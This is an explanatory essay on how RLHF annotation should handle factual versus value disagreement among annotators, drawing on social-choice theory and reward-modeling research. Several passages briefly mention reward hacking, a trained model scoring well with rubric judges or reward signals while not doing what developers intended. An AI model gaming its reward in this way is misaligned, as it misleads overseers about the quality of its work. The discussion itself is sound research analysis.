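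Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that it should matter whether experts' opinions are combined before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose one expert sees a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while another is certain of a severe one. When they learn that an outbreak has begun, the first becomes certain that it is mild, and the second remains certain that it is severe. These final opinions alone give no reason to trust one expert more than the other, but the earlier ones favor the second, because the first thought an outbreak unlikely. A developer could similarly track how well each annotator judges claims with known answers and give more weight to those who do well.

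### Knowing half the answer each

The restricted condition can recommend the wrong choice. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call this problem complementary ignorance. Suppose someone draws a card from a deck with a single joker. The chances are 49% for a red card, 49% for a black card and 2% for the joker. Alice learns privately that the card isn't black, and Bob learns privately that it isn't red. Each now gives the joker a 4% chance and would rather bet on an ordinary card. They have the same values and agree about every probability that matters to the bet, so the restricted condition recommends that bet. But their combined information rules out both colors, so the card must be the joker.

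The same thing could happen to annotators. Suppose a user asks where a meeting took place. Answer A says it was in Lyon or Lille, and answer B says Nice. One annotator knows it wasn't in Lyon, and another knows it wasn't in Lille. If Nice seemed very unlikely to begin with, both choose A, although together they know enough to rule A out. Averaging their stated probabilities for Nice would also favor A, because both probabilities are low.

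One could reply that Gilboa and colleagues meant their rule for beliefs that people hold before receiving private information. Mongin and Pivato answer that almost every real belief already rests on some information. Their preferred theorem leaves the group's probabilities unconnected to its members' probabilities wherever the members disagree. They admit this isn't a full solution, but at least it doesn't give a wrong answer.

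Conversation is a more practical remedy. In a related example by Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn with very few white balls and look only at their own. Someone then asks both whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Anyone who drew a white ball will say odd, because the other ball is probably black. If both say odd, both must have drawn white, so the number is even. Once they hear each other's answers, they can work this out and change their minds. Annotators who wrote "it wasn't in Lyon" and "it wasn't in Lille" would likewise give a developer, or each other, information that is missing from two votes for A.

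### A test for unanimous votes

A looser rule is easier to apply to annotation. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) start from the idea that only beliefs, not tastes, can be wrong. They would respect a unanimous choice only if some single belief would lead every person to make it. People's actual beliefs may differ, as long as their agreement doesn't depend on the difference.

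A developer who has asked annotators how strong their preference is in each case can check this directly. Let $p$ be a shared probability that A keeps people at home. Nadia prefers A only if $p$ is above 50% and Owen only if it is below, so no value of $p$ leads both to choose A, and their vote fails the test. If both had Nadia's values but were 90% and 60% sure that A keeps people at home, any $p$ above 50% would lead both to choose A, and their vote would pass. The test doesn't catch shared mistakes, though. Five annotators who all want correct advice and all believe that antibiotics cure flu would pass it when they chose B.

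Agreement not to commit can also be spurious. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians, Ann and Bob, who both think an event has between a 20% and an 80% chance of happening. Under a proposed reform, Ann would gain 30 units if the event happens and lose 70 if it doesn't, while Bob would lose 70 if it happens and gain 30 if it doesn't. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each would expect to gain 10 units at one end of the range, Ann at 80% and Bob at 20%. But whether or not the event happens, their average loss from the reform is 20 units. A developer who sees that every annotator has clicked "can't decide" should therefore not assume that they are all undecided for the same reason.

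### What annotators are there to do

These theorems assume that the group's opinion should come from its members. In annotation, this assumption is open to question, since a company could just want workers to apply its own policy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what some community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees.

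Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels | One winning label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether annotators agree | One winning label is usually enough |
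| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement | Keep the shares |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be allowed to write this? | Don't expect agreement | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

The standing of the five flu annotators would depend on their role. Tom, the nurse, is well placed to give evidence about antibiotics and Ines isn't, but their votes count equally on a panel with authority over priorities. Designers who put accuracy first could overrule Karim freely because he is a poor extension of them, but dropping him from a representative panel for disagreeing would defeat the panel's purpose.

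For facts, claims with known answers are a safer check than agreement, since a common misconception produces agreement too.

Existing projects often mix the roles. Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Yet they asked annotators for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers without explaining whose standards to use. One annotator might guess at company policy while another followed her own conscience. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests it partly explains why annotators often disagree.

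A company can also misdescribe annotators' role. If it says the public decided how its model should behave, but removes annotators who disagree with the company, it seems to hand responsibility to the public while keeping control itself.

### A pipeline for each kind of question

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators, instructions, checks and method of combining answers. In a single shared pipeline, conflicts arise before votes are combined, when annotators are chosen and questions are worded, so a better voting rule can't fix them. For example, the same group can't be both a panel of medical experts and a random sample of the public.

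In Coyne's scheme, judging whether a medicine's dose is correct requires evidence about a fact, while judging whether a word is offensive requires evidence about a community. Tone is mostly for the company to decide, since it has an interest in how its product sounds. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, annotators can extend the designers' judgment or exercise authority, but they can't provide evidence. Questions of fact and value can't always be handled in separate pipelines. For example, the question of who won the 2020 US presidential election has a correct answer, but Coyne would still give a representative group authority over whether a model should take a stance on it or decline to answer.

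More pipelines cost more money and use more computing power. They also make Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem relevant, because a developer who collects facts from experts and priorities from the public will sometimes train a model against the unanimous preference of both groups.

The proposal leaves open how much weight each pipeline should get when they conflict, as they do over the flu answers. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains a weighting, even if nobody chose it deliberately. HelpSteer2's weights, for example, came from a search for the best benchmark score. Coyne adds that the designers, some body of evidence or a representative group could settle the weighting.

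Even once it's settled who should choose the weights, choosing them is hard because their effect depends on the scales the annotators used. Suppose the accuracy pipeline puts A ahead by 1 point and the warmth pipeline puts B ahead by 1.5. If accuracy gets weight $w$ and warmth gets $1-w$, A wins when $w$ is above 0.6. If the warmth annotators had used a scale twice as wide, B would lead by 3 points on warmth, and A would need a $w$ above 0.75. A panel that voted for 70% accuracy would therefore choose A under the first scale and B under the second.

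It would be better to show the panel pairs of whole answers with the facts attached, then look for weights that reproduce its choices over many pairs. If panel members accept an attached note about antibiotics, for example, opposite beliefs about antibiotics alone can't explain why they choose the same answer.

The panel may still disagree. Coyne considers majority rule a reasonable starting point, and thinks it is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and have other chances to be in the majority. Karim might not have those chances, because if 60% of the panel always put accuracy first and 40% always put kindness first, the same people would lose the majority vote on every pair where accuracy and kindness conflict. Averaging everyone's preferred weights would let Karim's side win some of the closer cases, but the model would then follow a balance that nobody on the panel asked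 for.

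## Training differently on factual and value uncertainty

A developer who suspects why annotators disagree about a pair of answers can take that reason into account in training, along with the votes. Coyne's separate pipelines would collect factual judgments from some people and value judgments from others, but the developer still has to turn these judgments into a reward.

### Responses to a doubtful fact

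The most direct response is to check the claim. In the flu pair, someone can look up B's suggestion that antibiotics may help and lower B's score regardless of how annotators voted. If reference sources don't settle the question, the developer can send the pair to an expert or a stronger AI judge. A doctor, for example, could say whether B's wording would mislead someone whose flu has led to pneumonia.

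A simpler response is to give the label less weight. The usual training penalty for a pair in which the annotator picked A is $-\ln\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Multiplying this penalty by 0.2 gives the label a fifth of its usual influence on the scores. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) argues for accounting for annotators' reliability, because standard methods treat contested pairs like unanimous ones and so overfit to inconsistent labels. But lower weights don't correct a mistake that most annotators share. If most annotators believe that antibiotics cure flu, and the developer multiplies the penalties for all the labels on flu by 0.2, the scores that best fit those labels stay the same.

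Training can also reward an answer for stating how uncertain a claim is. Suppose a claim turns out to be true in 70% of similar cases. Under the Brier rule, an answer that presents it as certain scores 0.70 on average, and one that calls it 70% likely scores 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. This method suits facts that nobody knows yet, such as whether a particular patient's flu will lead to pneumonia. It doesn't suit the question about antibiotics, because the answer is known and Ines is just unsure of it. A model that learned from her doubt to say antibiotics "might or might not" act on flu viruses would be presenting a settled fact as uncertain.

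### Responses to a split over values

Checking the fact also changes the value question. Suppose the developer edits B so that it is still warm but recommends rest instead of antibiotics and correctly says that antibiotics won't help. Karim still gets a kind answer, Ines gets correct advice, and Tom no longer has to weigh an error against a cold tone. Much of their conflict arose because they had only two answers to choose from, but a chat model can write a new answer that avoids the problems of both.

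Some conflicts remain after this. For example, Karim and his colleague both know how likely flu is to lead to pneumonia, but only his colleague thinks the answer should warn a frightened patient who didn't ask about the risk. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators want the warning.

The developer could keep the split by training the reward model on the shares, which puts the answer with the warning ahead by 0.41, as for any 60/40 split. The next stage of training can undo this, however. With the usual penalty for straying from the starting model $\pi_0$, the ideal trained model gives each answer $y$ with probability

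$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model includes the warning half of the time, the trained model includes it 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, but 98% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1. Even the 60% is an odd way to respect Karim's view, since it leaves each patient's answer to chance.

Adapting to the user makes more sense when the uncertainty is about values. The model could ask whether the patient wants to hear about complications. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) describes separate reward models for different groups of workers, each of which fitted its own group's preferences better. The paper describes this work as preliminary and recommends studying whether the gain justifies the extra computing. The fact check has to come first, because otherwise a group that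 believes antibiotics work for flu would get a reward model that favors answers saying so.

On contested public questions, an answer can set out several views. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment across race and religion. A model trained on the majority's choice would learn to take one side of an almost even split. Chua and colleagues want training to preserve all the valid answers.

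Finally, the developer can follow a stated policy. For prompts that raise safety issues, *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a system that assigns each prompt a response mode, such as offering helpline information, refusing with a brief explanation, or answering the harmless part of a request and ignoring the rest. NVIDIA then generates example responses that fit the mode and trains on them. A similar policy for flu could require one calm sentence about the warning signs of pneumonia. This would overrule Karim, but he could argue with the policy because it would be stated openly.

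### A preference score with checks added

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system that covers part of the factual route. It adds the results of separate checks to an ordinary preference score:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i\in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the preference score, each $a_i$ is the result of one check, and $\lambda$ and $w_i$ are weights. A language model acting as a router reads the prompt and chooses the set of checks $A_x$.

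One check scores factual accuracy. To save time, it covers only the claims on which the two answers differ. It generates search queries about those differences, gathers evidence from the web or from a language model's own knowledge, and gives each answer a 0 or a 1. The other checks whether each answer follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. It generates a short program to test each instruction and averages the results.

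Suppose the preference model scores the curt answer A at 0.3 and the kind answer B at 0.8, and the factual check scores A at 1 and B at 0. Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1.0, so A wins by 1.3 to 0.8. If the preference model had scored B more than one point above A, B would have won despite its error. The weights determine how much kindness can make up for a false claim. Tom can't answer that question, and Karim and his colleague answer it differently.

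The researchers tested the system on pairs in which one answer was better for a known reason. The RM-Bench and JudgeBench pairs involve factual correctness, and in IFBench one answer breaks an explicit instruction. The table shows how often the version built on GPT-4o mini picked the better answer. When the researchers removed a check, they had the same language model rate the answers directly instead.

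| Version | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 73.1% | 68.2% | 75.5% |
| No factual check | 54.0% | 52.9% | 73.6% |
| No instruction check | 74.7% | 66.2% | 60.4% |
| Neither check | 55.4% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| The right check chosen every time | 76.7% | 70.1% | 77.5% |

Each check helped mainly with the kind of error it was built to find, so the gains don't come merely from consulting another language model. The preference model alone did worse than guessing on the harder RM-Bench pairs (34.6%), while the full system reached 60.2%. Using web search instead of the model's own knowledge lowered the JudgeBench score from 68.2% to 60.7%, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant material.

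Peng and colleagues also used a cheaper version of the system to choose training pairs for a small chat model. Training on pairs chosen by the preference score alone lowered the model's accuracy on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions from 54.8% to 51.6%, while training on pairs chosen with the checks raised it slightly, to 55.3%. But nearly all of these tests have right answers, so they provide little evidence about what the system does where people's values differ.

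### Asking a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a fast preference model for most pairs of answers and send the rest to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before giving a verdict. For each pair, the fast model estimates how much better one answer is than the other and gives a score for epistemic uncertainty, which rises as the pair gets less like those in its training data. Pairs with an uncertainty score above a set threshold go to DeepSeek-R1.

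The researchers deliberately don't use aleatoric uncertainty to decide which pairs to refer to a stronger judge. They reason that this uncertainty is inherent in human preferences, so a stronger judge wouldn't help much. This is sensible for Karim and his colleague, but a judge with the relevant medical knowledge would help a great deal where annotators disagree about what antibiotics do.

The system could also refer a conflict between kindness and accuracy to the judge, DeepSeek-R1, merely because such conflicts were rare in its training data. Training treats the judge's verdict as almost certain unless the verdict is a tie, so DeepSeek-R1's priorities would replace the annotators'.

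On RM-Bench, Xu and colleagues compared referring the most uncertain 44% of pairs with referring the same number at random:

| Pairs referred | Maths | Code | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 54.2% | 67.1% | 91.2% |
| 44%, at random | 76.8% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 91.6% |
| 44%, most uncertain | 83.5% | 78.3% | 73.2% | 92.7% |
| All | 95.7% | 87.8% | 76.8% | 92.0% |

Accuracy rose by 24 points in maths and code, where answers are usually right or wrong, but by only 6 in chat, although chat had plenty of room to improve. A strong judge seems to help most on questions that have a correct answer.

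The effect on a trained chat model was much smaller. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, was 28.1% with no referrals, 29.8% when the system referred the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it referred about as many at random.

### Sorting questions by how many right answers they have

A developer could instead sort the prompts before training. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompts with a single correct answer from prompts with several. Three annotators sorted 150 pairs of answers this way and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. An ordinary reward model's predictions correlated more strongly with these estimates for the 44 pairs with a single correct answer (0.80) than for the 106 with several (0.57).

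To improve the weaker figure, the researchers had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times, as a stand-in for ten people. If $k$ of the $n$ judgments favour the first answer, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2}$$

which is 1 when all ten agree, 0.4 when they split seven to three, and 0 when they split evenly. The training penalty becomes $-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m)$, which pushes the two scores further apart when the simulated people agree. The correlation rose to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 for those with one.

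The rise is small for a sample of this size. The sorting was also used only in the test, and training applied the same margin rule to every pair. If the simulated people split evenly over the flu answers because half of them were wrong about antibiotics, the margin would be zero, just as it would be for an even split over tone. A system that acted on the sorting could look up the answer for single-answer prompts, set the margin to 1, and use smaller margins only for matters of taste.

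Sorting the claims in a response would be safer than sorting prompts, because a prompt with many good answers can still receive a false one. For example, "Write something to cheer up my friend who has flu" has no single correct answer, but a message that recommends antibiotics is still medically wrong. Peng and colleagues' router could miss this kind of error because it chooses checks from the prompt alone.

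### Checkable rewards and rubrics in 2026

Large laboratories now make a related division between tasks that are easy to verify and tasks that are hard to verify. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its models, describes using simple programs and test cases to reward answers to easily verified tasks. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has dropped reward models that output only a number. Instead, the model being trained grades answers using rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it to grade as well as to answer. The report states that this method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

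*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instead separates factual from logical criteria within a single answer. Its judge scores a research report from 0 to 4 on one criterion at a time. For factual criteria, the judge also receives supporting evidence and is told not to give credit for merely mentioning a related topic.

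None of this separates facts from values. DeepSeek's division depends on how easily a machine can check the result. No simple program can answer the factual question of whether antibiotics would help a particular patient, but one can easily enforce a 100-word limit, which is purely a preference about length. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s logical criteria cover comparison and reasoning, but not Karim's priorities.

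Someone also has to judge how to balance a rubric's criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training with rubrics made answers to science questions more complete but less focused. One AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons. Those answers almost never passed a check for redundancy, which the untrained model's answers passed 35% to 42% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra completeness worth the extra length, but another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, did not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar conflict, in which judges with a rubric preferred the trained model and judges without one preferred the original. Checking each criterion more accurately didn't remove the conflict.

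### When disagreement lowers the reward

Some training methods respond to disagreement by trusting the reward less, whatever the cause. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, replaces the estimated value $\mu$ of an action with

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

where $\sigma_m$ measures how far several copies of the model disagree and $\sigma_h$ how far annotators do. The constants $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how heavily each counts.

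Singha tested this mainly in a small grid world with traps that seem rewarding but are harmful. An ordinary learner fell into a trap about 16 times per episode, and one that used the full formula almost never did. Without $\sigma_h$, the learner fell in 4 times per episode, so including the annotators' disagreement helped.

The annotators, however, were three simple programs that Singha designed to differ over the traps. One gave stable, cautious ratings, another rated the traps as mildly attractive, and the third rated them erratically, so disagreement reliably indicated a misleading reward. The method formally assumes that a reward can be further from the truth where uncertainty is higher. That may hold when annotators are unsure of a fact, but Karim and his colleague can disagree strongly without either being mistaken.

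In the flu example, suppose half of a large group of annotators rate an answer 10 and half rate it 2, for a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. Suppose also that half rate a vaguer answer 6 and half rate it 4, for a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. If $\lambda\beta$ is 1 and the copies of the model agree, the formula gives 6/5 = 1.2 for the divisive answer and 5/2 = 2.5 for the vague one. Training therefore favours the vague answer, when it would otherwise have favoured the divisive one.

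If the divisive answer recommends antibiotics, and the people who rated it 10 believe antibiotics cure flu, preferring the vague answer is prudent. Informed annotators would all have rated the divisive answer 2, so its mean of 6 was inflated. The vague answer, which advises rest and a call to the pharmacist, is safer.

Now suppose that all the annotators know the medicine and both answers are accurate. The divisive answer is warm and chatty, which half of the annotators love and half find tiresome, and the vague one is politely neutral. The ratings are the same as before, so the formula again picks the answer that nobody rates above 6. This time the mean of 6 is a fair summary of what people want. If the people who dislike the chatty answer would give a brisk one a 10, a model that adapted to each user could please everyone.

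The penalty can backfire even when the dispute is factual. If the divisive answer correctly states that antibiotics don't act on flu viruses, and its low ratings come from people who believe they do, informed annotators would all give it a 10. The formula still scores the vague answer higher, so a model trained this way would learn to avoid true statements that many people reject. The penalty is therefore a fallback for claims that nobody can check.

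Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and make it costlier to move away from the starting model where the reward is uncertain. For each answer, training maximises

$$r - \sigma^2\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the divisive answer or the vague one. If $\sigma^2$ were 1 for both, the ideal trained model would give the divisive answer 73% of the time. With the actual variances of 16 and 1, it does so only 21% of the time.

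The method makes sense for errors in the reward model. When Banerjee and colleagues measured variance as the disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data, the share of training runs that ended worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. The average reward didn't change significantly.

In other experiments they asked a language model to represent a "*diverse* population of human beings" and give a range of scores for a text's aesthetic value, wider where people would disagree strongly. They treated the midpoint as the true reward and the width as noise. This counts differences in taste as measurement error, so training again pushes less strongly towards writing that some people love and others hate.

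Votes alone also can't determine the variance, as Fang and colleagues showed, so a developer who learns the variance from votes may be penalising an arbitrary number.

### The case for a single score

Separate treatment works only if the developer can tell factual questions from value questions. Treating a factual question as a value question preserves errors as legitimate points of view, while treating a value question as a factual one presents one judge's opinion as the truth. If each misclassification does three times as much harm as a correct classification does good, the developer must classify more than 75% of questions correctly for separate treatment to do more good than harm.

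Peng and colleagues' results show how much routing can matter. When they built the system on the weaker Llama 3 8B, it picked the right JudgeBench answer 52.9% of the time with its own routing and 73.1% when the researchers chose the check. With GPT-4o mini the gap was only about two points, so better models may shrink the problem. Training may also work despite some mistakes, since *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that training of this kind is robust to erroneous rewards. But scattered errors are probably easier to tolerate than consistent ones, and a router that always mistook medical misconceptions for opinions would push training in the same direction every time.

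Another objection is that referring pairs takes time. Xu and colleagues needed 518 seconds to score all the RM-Bench pairs with the fast model alone, 3,007 seconds when they referred 44% of the pairs, and 5,642 seconds when they referred all of them. Human experts would be far slower. Training itself need not be separate, however. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on many kinds of task at once was more stable than training in stages, and less prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

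Separate scores also have to be combined eventually. DeepSeek merges its specialist models by giving each a weight, typically based on the model's relative importance, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a similar weight for each domain. A developer could avoid weights by rejecting any answer that contains a false claim before considering preferences. But that rule is a value judgment too, because it puts accuracy above any amount of kindness, and it would reject an otherwise excellent answer for getting a minor date wrong.

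A single strong judge may do nearly as well as a system with separate checks. In Peng and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 compared the answers without those checks and scored 69.1% overall, against 72.5% for the full system. On JudgeBench, it beat the full system by 74.4% to 68.2%. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and a judge with more medical knowledge has less need of a separate fact check.

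A single score can keep most of the benefit of separation if the developer uses a two-part form to correct each annotator's facts, then fits one ordinary reward model to the corrected votes. Separate scores might add nothing if the developer wants one model with the same balance of priorities for everybody. They would be useful if the balance had to differ between users or change later, since a developer can't easily adjust the weight of kindness in a single score.

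No published study appears to have compared the two approaches directly by training the same chat model once with facts and values treated separately and once with a single score fitted to the same information. Peng and colleagues come closest, but their system had access to evidence that the preference model lacked, so its advantage may come from the extra knowledge rather than from keeping the checks separate. Xu and colleagues compared their referrals with random ones and sorted pairs by unfamiliarity, not by whether facts or values were in doubt. Laboratory reports help little because, as *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* points out, most published recipes train on a mixture of datasets and show only what the whole mixture adds.

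A fair test would give both systems the same fact-checked votes. It would also measure more than accuracy, because a system could get every medical claim right and still give Karim and his colleague an answer that neither wanted.
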